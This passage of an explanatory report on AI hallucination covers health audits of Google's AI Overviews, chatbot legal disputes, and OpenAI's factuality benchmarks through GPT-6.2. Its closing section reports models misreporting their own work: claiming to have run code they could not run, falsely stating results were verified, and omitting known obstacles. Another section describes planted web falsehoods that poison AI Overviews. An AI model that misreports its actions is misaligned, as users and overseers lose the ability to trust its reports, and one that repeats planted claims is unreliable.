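According to Search Engine Journal, Google told the newspaper that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the Overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources. Google had nevertheless removed some of its health summaries by 11 January, according to The Guardian (2026). Sify names two of the affected searches, both about the normal range of liver tests. Reid had written in 2024 that Google doesn't simply fix searches one by one. Removing an Overview from one search protects the people who use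 those words, but it doesn't change what the model writes for anyone else. In a later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused the company of giving too little prominence to warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

The Guardian's reporters were looking for bad answers, so their examples can't show how often Overviews give them. Academic audits come closer to measuring this. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the Overviews and 7% of the featured snippets. Google says Overviews match featured snippets on accuracy, but the 7% figure suggests that snippets are a low standard for safety.

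*Does the Citation Matter?*, by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), is the newest and largest health audit. They sent 3,611 questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors specified what a good answer to each question should contain and, often, what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

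Most Overviews passed a general check for factual errors. But for 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had listed specific claims that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful, such as a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. The doctors had picked mistakes they thought likely, so this isn't the error rate for health searches in general. More often, Overviews lost marks for leaving things out. In emergencies, 94.9% referred the person to care with appropriate urgency.

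Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the pages cited in AI Overviews supported only about 57% of the statements that had links, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. This estimate corrects for the errors of their automatic checker, an earlier version of Oumi's. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Xu and colleagues had found support for almost 95% of health claims, but their sample included only 74 health Overviews, and HealthBench's questions are longer and harder than typical searches.

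Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well the links supported an Overview and how accurate it was. The Overviews with no links, about 9% of the total, scored as well as the others. Gemini may write much of the answer from what it learned in training, or Google's system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell which is right, and they add that the web pages themselves may be out of date. Either of the first two explanations would make an Overview more like an ordinary chatbot's answer than Google suggested in 2024, when it said that Overviews were "not simply generating an output based on training data".

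### Planted falsehoods

AI Overviews still repeat false claims from web pages, and some people now plant those claims on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that he had made up. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating. Adriance told the Times that most examples of this kind were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

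*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Looking up a new acquaintance is a realistic search, but the web has little reliable information about most private individuals, so such a search easily runs into the same kind of data void as a search for how many rocks to eat.

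The nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts and listed inaccurate information among several faults, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Google disputed the report. Australian researchers found that Overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories, according to *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026). Google prints a reminder under each Overview that AI can make mistakes, but a German court has held the company liable for false answers, as *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported in June.

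## Chatbots that invented company policies and crimes, 2023 to 2025

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false answer, more than two years before the German ruling against Google. The case is one of four well-known disputes over automated assistants that misstated a company's rules or a person's past. Air Canada had to pay. In the other three, a software start-up apologised, a court in Georgia cleared OpenAI, and European regulators have yet to reach a decision.

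### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower price if they submitted a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

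Air Canada's actual policy excluded claims made after the trip. The chatbot's answer included a link to the page that explained this, according to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay.

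Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his paraphrase, although they became famous as Air Canada's defence. He called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

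The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which means failing to take reasonable care that what you tell a customer is accurate. The link to the correct page did not save Air Canada. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (Two slips of $10 in his arithmetic both went against Moffatt, who should have received about $20 more.)

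Nothing in the ruling shows that a language model wrote the chatbot's answer, although writers often list the case among AI hallucinations. AI Global Tech's *An AI customer service chatbot made up* (2025), for example, describes the refund policy as "invented by its own chatbot". Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted chatbot, which returns text that staff wrote in advance, could have given the same answer if staff had written the rule incorrectly. The employee's remark that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot is consistent with a script but doesn't prove there was one.

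Rivers treated a chatbot and an ordinary web page alike, so the technology made no difference to the result. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision matters for who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes, but it can't be used as evidence of how often language models fabricate.

### Cursor's one-device rule

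The Cursor case definitely involved AI. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, noticed they were being logged out when they switched computers. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", who said Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

There was no such rule, and Sam was a bot. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces two statements by Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, who said customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. The logouts apparently came from a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. It appeared on slow connections. The bot's false explanation was plausible, since many software companies limit the number of devices, and it made the bug sound like a deliberate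 policy.

The user posted Sam's reply on Reddit, then wrote "I literally just cancelled my sub" and added that their workplace was dropping Cursor completely. Others said they were cancelling too. The company issued a correction three hours later, according to AI Global Tech. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database also records cancellations, but the number of customers who left is unknown.

Nobody went to court. Truell apologised, refunded the developer who had raised the issue, and said that Cursor now labelled AI-written replies to support emails. The labels addressed a complaint from Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who blamed the company for not telling customers that Sam was a bot (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Cursor's customers had received a signed email that appeared to come from an employee, without the warning about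 errors that ChatGPT shows its users.

Sam's answer was a confident fabrication, given in the year by which Suleyman had expected hallucinations to be largely gone. Truell did not name the model behind Sam in his statements, so the incident is not evidence for or against any particular release.

### ChatGPT's summary of a lawsuit it could not read

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what followed. It is one side's brief, but it draws on the conversation logs and sworn testimony.

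Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In a new conversation, he gave ChatGPT only a link to the document. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access, and it correctly replied that it could not retrieve documents. Riehl sent the link alone again, and ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it did not name.

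Riehl asked ChatGPT once more whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights campaigner who was an old friend of Riehl's. When Riehl asked for the passage about Walters, ChatGPT produced a paragraph that falsely identified him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer. It also gave a case number that belonged to an unrelated case, as did the docket number of the fake *Varghese* decision.

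Walters had never held either post, and the foundation had not sued him or accused him of anything. He acted as a spokesman for it, which may be why his name came up. This is a guess, as is Marcus's explanation of why a Google summary called Harry Shearer British.

ChatGPT correctly declined to answer at first, then answered when Riehl repeated the request without adding any information. Later in the conversation it correctly declined again, replying that it had no news reports about the case because its knowledge ended in September 2021. But when Riehl told it that its answers had nothing to do with the document, it replied that the document appeared to be "a genuine legal complaint filed by Alan M. Gottlieb against Mark Walters". Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, had already told Riehl by phone that the story was made up.

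The next day Riehl and Walters each entered the exact same prompts again and did not get the accusation. OpenAI used this to present the error as a "momentary misstep". Two attempts are weak evidence of that, because even if the false answer came up a third of the time, there would be about a 44% chance that two independent attempts would both miss it.

### Why the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI

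Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023. The court refused to dismiss the case early on, without explaining why, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an overview by the American law firm Haynes Boone, notes that she gave three reasons, each sufficient to defeat Walters's claim.

Cason's first reason was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. She relied partly on OpenAI's disclaimers. Riehl had accepted terms of use that warned of incorrect output, and a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". That is more specific than the warning Schwartz's lawyers had complained about in *Mata v. Avianca*. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give what he called "flat-out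 fictional" responses, and the lawsuit was newer than anything in the model's training data.

Riehl's disbelief was a separate point against the defamation claim. OpenAI argued that under Georgia law a statement cannot defame someone if nobody who read it believed it, and Cason agreed that Riehl had not believed it. He was very well placed to reject the story because he had the real complaint and knew who ran the foundation's finances.

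A footnote in OpenAI's brief suggests that Riehl did not entirely disbelieve the output. He testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters that it had found in nonpublic files. He searched the web for embezzlement accusations and then called Gottlieb. OpenAI answered that no reasonable user could have read the output that way. OpenAI may be right, but someone who had no complaint to check the output against and could not call Gottlieb would have had only the general warning, which applies equally to ChatGPT's true and false statements.

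Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Because he was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. AEI, an American think tank, quotes her finding that he had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. A public figure seems unlikely ever to meet this test for a sentence that a model composes on the spot, unless the company had received an earlier complaint about it.

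Cason also found no negligence, the lower standard that applies to private people. According to the ABA Journal, Walters' lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public" if it invented falsehoods about people. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters produced nobody to contradict him. Her finding therefore rests as much on Walters' lack of evidence as on any judgement of how careful OpenAI was.

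The third reason was the lack of damages. Walters confirmed under oath that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Riehl had never repeated the story as true, and Walters had told friends about the "massive publicity" the lawsuit brought him. He also could not get punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

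In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman calls the lawsuit terrible and warns that such a weak case offers only limited guidance. He writes that suits of this type are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim. He also objects that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard by which a court would judge it. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) considers the case worth revisiting for what it left unresolved.

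Rivers thought it reasonable for a customer to rely on a chatbot without looking elsewhere, while Cason expected a reader to verify what ChatGPT wrote, but the cases differed. Air Canada was telling a customer about its own fares, which it could easily have got right, and the ruling mentions no warning beside the chatbot. OpenAI offered a general tool with warnings attached, and the user was a journalist asking about a third party. AEI reads Cason's decision as a reason for journalists not to rely on such tools, because publishing an unreliable answer could make them negligent. Lawyers already have a formal duty to check what they cite, while a customer asking an airline about a fare has no such duty.

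Two later claims produced no judgment on liability. Haynes Boone reports that the activist Robby Starbuck settled his suit against Meta and that a case against Microsoft went to arbitration, which is private. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. No decision on whether Google is liable appears to have been published. If the company can prove that it lost customers, it will have shown damages, which Walters did not.

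### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said that he had tried to kill his third son, that he was serving 21 years in prison, and that the case had shocked the nation.

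Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but some details in ChatGPT's story matched his life. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy group filed on his behalf, he has three sons, his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was similar to the real one. It is unclear where ChatGPT got these details. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model inventing a Norwegian family could name it by chance, but it would be less likely to guess three sons with a similar age gap.

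The true details made the answer more dangerous because someone who knew Holmen slightly would recognise the town and the children, and might then believe the rest. Holmen told the BBC that "some think that there is no smoke without fire". Like Walters, he had no evidence that anyone had acted on the story. The complaint describes him as deeply troubled and refers to the harm the story could do if it leaked in his community.

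Noyb relied on the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, which also applies in Norway, rather than suing for defamation. As OpenAI explained in its brief in the Walters case, defamation requires a false statement that reaches a third party, and Holmen had read this one himself. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. Under this rule, it shouldn't matter whether a reader believed the story.

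In the Georgia case, OpenAI's warnings helped show that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. Noyb instead treats similar language, in which OpenAI accepts that its output may not reflect "real people, places, or facts", as an admission that its model can't comply with the accuracy rule. This argument is strong if the rule requires correct output, but weaker if it requires only reasonable efforts, because OpenAI could then cite the work on reducing errors that impressed Cason.

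Noyb filed the complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and train the model further so that its answers about Holmen become accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine. Penalties can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

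Deleting the output may be difficult. OpenAI can remove the saved conversation, which Noyb could link to, but the model probably does not contain the murder story as a record that someone could find and erase, because it generates each answer anew. Noyb acknowledged that OpenAI had since released a model that searches the web and might be less likely to repeat the story.

The complaint has made little visible progress. Noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI made its decisions in the United States and its Dublin office was mostly a sales operation. It accused the company of using that office to shelter behind the Irish regulator's inaction. But an entry in noyb's case log dated 30 June 2025 lists the Irish regulator as the lead authority. That was still the latest entry in late November 2026, twenty months after the filing, and the case was listed as pending. An earlier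 noyb complaint about inaccurate data in ChatGPT, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, similarly moved from the Austrian authority to the Irish one.

Nobody has yet been held responsible for the story about Holmen, and European regulators have so far imposed few lasting sanctions on OpenAI. Italy's authority fined it €15 million in November 2024 for several violations, but a court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The Forum adds that no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's first months on the market, and suspects that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen the pending cases.

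### People and rules that few texts describe

Language models make more errors about rare facts, and ChatGPT's training text can hardly have mentioned Holmen, so the model had almost no true information about him to make an invented murder conviction less likely. Asking who someone is also implies that the person is known for something. If Norwegians with ordinary names mostly appear in the news because of crimes or accidents, a crime is a plausible way to continue the answer.

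People also rarely write down that something did not happen. No article reported that Holmen had not killed his children. Companies seldom list the limits they don't impose on customers, so Sam probably could not have found a page stating that Cursor had no one-device rule. Both cases resemble what Google called a data void when it explained the advice to eat rocks.

The other two cases fit this pattern less well. There was plenty of text about Walters, though none about a lawsuit filed that same day. Air Canada had published its bereavement policy and the chatbot linked to it, so someone at the airline could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the policy.

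Retrieval can help when a correct page exists. An assistant that searches the web for Holmen's name today will find articles about the false accusation and should be able to report that it is false. But one of Google's Overviews recommended glue on pizza again after retrieving a news article about that mistake, so a model may still repeat a false claim from an article that corrects it.

Errors about private people are also unlikely to become public. Astronomers around the world could correct Bard's claim about the telescope, and Cursor's customers compared their experiences on Reddit. Holmen found out about the murder story because he typed in his own name. If an employer or landlord had done so instead and turned him down, he might never have learned why.

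## OpenAI's own measurements, from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and after

A developer can find errors without waiting for someone like Holmen to do so, by asking each new model questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. OpenAI has published such results since 2023 for many of the models behind ChatGPT, but it chose the tests, ran them itself and changed them several times.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored 40% higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factuality tests. The GPT-4 technical report put the gain at 19 percentage points on nine sets of questions designed to trip models up, which both models answered without searching the web. Both figures fit if GPT-3.5 scored a little under 50% and GPT-4 in the high 60s, which would mean that about a third of GPT-4's answers still fell short.

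GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was large, and it addressed a real weakness, since GPT-3.5 had generated the false claim that Mark Walters embezzled money. But OpenAI did not publish the questions, and a single accuracy score can't show whether GPT-4 had learned more facts or had become better at declining to answer.

### o3 and questions about people

From late 2024 OpenAI also released reasoning models, which write out a long internal chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI says that training teaches them to "recognize their mistakes", which might make them hallucinate less. It released two of these models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) compared them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 questions, and on PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people.

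In this card too, the hallucination rate appears to be a share of all questions, since it never adds up to more than 100% with the accuracy. The models probably had no web access, because OpenAI later labelled similar SimpleQA scores for o3 "no web". On this reading, the results were:

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
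| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. A lack of knowledge can't explain o3's hallucinations, since o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 on both tests. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

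The scores are consistent with this. On PersonQA, o3 attempted 92 of every 100 questions, while o1 attempted 63. o3 could have reached its totals by repeating all of o1's answers and guessing at 29 more questions, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. OpenAI published only totals, so the real overlap may have been different. On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives nine more attempts, with two right and seven wrong.

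Two changes therefore explain why the PersonQA rate doubled from 16% to 33%. The larger is that o3 almost stopped abstaining. It was also less reliable when it did answer, perhaps because the additional questions were the hard ones that o1 had skipped. Its accuracy across all questions was still 12 percentage points higher than o1's.

The fact that o3 made "more claims" does not explain why it attempted an answer so much more often. OpenAI acknowledged that "more research is needed to understand the cause". Later that year, Kalai and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, argued that tests that give no credit for abstaining lead models to guess.

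This is the clearest counterexample in OpenAI's figures to the claim that each new model fabricated less than the one before. OpenAI compared o1 and o3 on the same questions and published the results together, and the seven-point increase on SimpleQA is far too large to be sampling error with 4,000 questions. The increase does not show that ChatGPT as a whole got worse that April, because most users were talking to GPT-4o, then the default model.

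### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It consisted mainly of a fast model that answered most questions (GPT-5 main) and a reasoning model for harder ones (GPT-5 thinking), with a router choosing between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 main with GPT-4o and GPT-5 thinking with o3.

For its most realistic test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and left browsing on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. A grading model, which could also search the web, picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for errors. The hallucination rate here is the share of claims with any error, major or minor, so it isn't comparable with the rates for PersonQA and SimpleQA, which count questions. The results appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

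| Model, browsing on | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The last column, calculated from the first and third columns of figures, shows the trade-off for users. GPT-5 thinking made about 0.5 fewer correct claims per response than o3 and roughly 70% fewer incorrect ones. GPT-5 main improved less, making about 0.9 fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o and only 0.4 fewer incorrect ones. Its shorter answers can't explain why a smaller share of its claims was wrong, but they probably help explain why so many fewer of its responses contained a major error.

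o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same error rates on this test. OpenAI did not include o1, so the chart doesn't show whether the deterioration from o1 to o3 also affected ordinary conversations. Browsing may have hidden some of it, because a model that can look up an answer has less need to guess.

The grading model is the weakest part of the test, because people who independently assessed the claims agreed with it only 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed. Still, 25% disagreement is much larger than an error rate of 4.5%, so the exact error rates are doubtful. The difference between o3 and GPT-5 thinking is more trustworthy, because the same grader judged both and the gap is very wide.

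### The same models without browsing

Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its API without browsing, so the models have to rely on what they learned in training. To test factual accuracy in this setting, OpenAI used LongFact prompts for detailed answers about concepts or particular people, places and things, and FActScore prompts for biographies. It had o3 list the factual claims in each answer and then check them on the web in batches of ten.

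OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives the share of claims that were wrong. On the two parts of LongFact, the rates were 5.9% and 7.9% for o3 and 1.1% and 1.4% for GPT-5 thinking. On the biographies, they were 24.2% for o3 and 3.7% for GPT-5 thinking. The grader was o3 itself, so there is no obvious reason to think that harsh grading explains its high rate on the biographies. PersonQA also tests claims about people, and o3 had done much worse than o1 on it.

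The everyday model may not have improved on this test. If the bars in the chart follow the order of its legend, GPT-4o was wrong in 5.6% of its biographical claims and GPT-5 main in 6.9%. In that case, o3 also made more than four times as many errors per claim as the older GPT-4o, though the two were nearly level when they could browse.

GPT-5 thinking's advantage over o3 also shrinks on SimpleQA. These are shares of all questions, again without the web:

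| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| GPT-5 main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

OpenAI called the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 thinking slight. In August it reported hallucination rates on SimpleQA of 46% for o3 and 40% for GPT-5 thinking, but in April it had reported 51% for o3. OpenAI says in its cards that it takes comparison figures from the latest version of each model, so they may differ from those published at launch. Comparing GPT-5 thinking's 40% with the 51% in o3's own card would make the improvement look like 11 points instead of six.

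The small model changed far more. GPT-5 thinking mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but it made only about a third as many errors because it abstained on half the questions. OpenAI had evidently found a way to make a model abstain much more often, but it did so far less with the large model, which gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 89% of the questions it did not get right.

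### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6

GPT-5.1 reportedly undid a little of this progress. The news site Aigazine gives figures, which it attributes to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from a test with thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access again checked for errors.

| Thinking version | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
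| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If each model were tested on 3,000 prompts, for example, the rise from 7.3% to 8.8% would be about twice the sampling error, so GPT-5.1 was probably worse. GPT-5.1 had also done worse than the best GPT-4o release in the legal citation test by Liu and colleagues.

According to AINews, OpenAI said that responses from GPT-5.2's thinking model contained errors 30% less often than those from GPT-5.1. The figures above fit that claim reasonably well, but GPT-5.1 was a weak baseline. GPT-5.2's responses contained a major error only about a fifth less often than GPT-5's.

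These figures also aren't comparable with those from August 2025. In that month's chart, GPT-5 thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. In the later figures, the first rate is about a quarter as high and the second is 50% higher. A change in the model could hardly have caused both, so OpenAI must have altered the prompts, the grader or the way it counted errors. o3's 12.7% and GPT-5.2's 0.8% therefore can't be used to show a sixteenfold fall.

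By May 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's new default model, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than its predecessor, Peters reported for The Verge. OpenAI also said the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects like medicine, law and finance.

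OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) narrowed its hallucination section to one test, which used conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported errors significantly less often.

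This test is useful because it consists of mistakes that real users noticed and cared about, but it favours new models. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in a hundred wrong, but not the same 10. A test built from the first model's failures would make it look much worse than the second, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI drew the conversations from users of its "prior models", so some of the improvement may come from this selection. The effect should be strongest on the second measure, which tracks whether a new model repeats an old model's mistake.

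OpenAI also took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final response instead, and used another model to label the results. Concealed uncertainty fell by 10%. But OpenAI mentioned increases that it did not consider particularly high-risk, explaining that "the overall rate of fabricated facts is very low" and that the labels for this category were less precise. Fabrication therefore seems to have risen a little between the two releases, from a low level. The rise deserves some weight despite the imprecise labels, because this simulation is closer to ordinary use than the flagged conversations are.

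A month later OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The article's opening restates this as 68% fewer factual errors, which is a different measure because one response can contain several errors. The new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, according to the update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), so the comparison reflects a change that many users experienced. It is much less informative about progress between the strongest models, where OpenAI had described the improvement in July as slight.

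The improvement was apparently larger with the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, especially when the models spent little time reasoning. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

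Two cheaper models followed later that month. OpenAI trained them with similar methods and wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that they shared Astra's advances in factuality. It kept the flagged conversations as a test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for their October update.

### Work the models had not done

A model can also make false claims about its own actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and published its findings in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* on the day OpenAI released the final version. The pre-release version had no tool for running code, but often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, the model often defended them or explained them as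 copying errors.

Transluce suggested several causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers does little to encourage a model to say when it can't do something. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may keep describing the tool when it no longer has one. OpenAI's reasoning models do not keep their chain of thought from earlier turns, so a model asked how it reached an earlier answer may make up a plausible history.

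These were hypotheses, and the one about lost reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT told Schwartz in 2023 that it had double-checked the *Varghese* decision, and the models of that time had no hidden chain of thought to lose. But Transluce found false claims about running code more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other recent models, which suggests that the newer training made an existing problem worse.

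OpenAI acknowledged the problem in GPT-5's system card, where it wrote that o3 would sometimes claim to have taken actions it had not taken, or "fabricate prior experiences". It gave GPT-5 thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. OpenAI then tested how often the two models misled the user:

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
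|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

The missing-image test is a particularly clean test of fabrication. OpenAI removed every image from a set of questions about charts, and o3 still gave a deceptive response 87% of the time. GPT-5 thinking did so 9% of the time, which is an impressive drop, but OpenAI had trained it on tasks with missing images and broken tools, so the test was close to its training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of underspecified or unanswerable questions, GPT-5 thinking abstained in only 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. That smaller gain may better indicate how far the training carried over to other kinds of question.

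Later models still did this at times. In July 2026 OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol had updated an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, it found that the program had assigned the expected result instead of computing it. OpenAI nevertheless predicted from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

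GPT-6 Astra did considerably better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that OpenAI designed to provoke such behaviour. When a task would normally require a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. Both comparisons are for the highest level of reasoning effort, and OpenAI ran them without the standard instructions against deception that it includes in its own products.

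The next release did slightly worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section on this behaviour, which OpenAI calls blocker deception. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gives a missing file as an example and says that instructions added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

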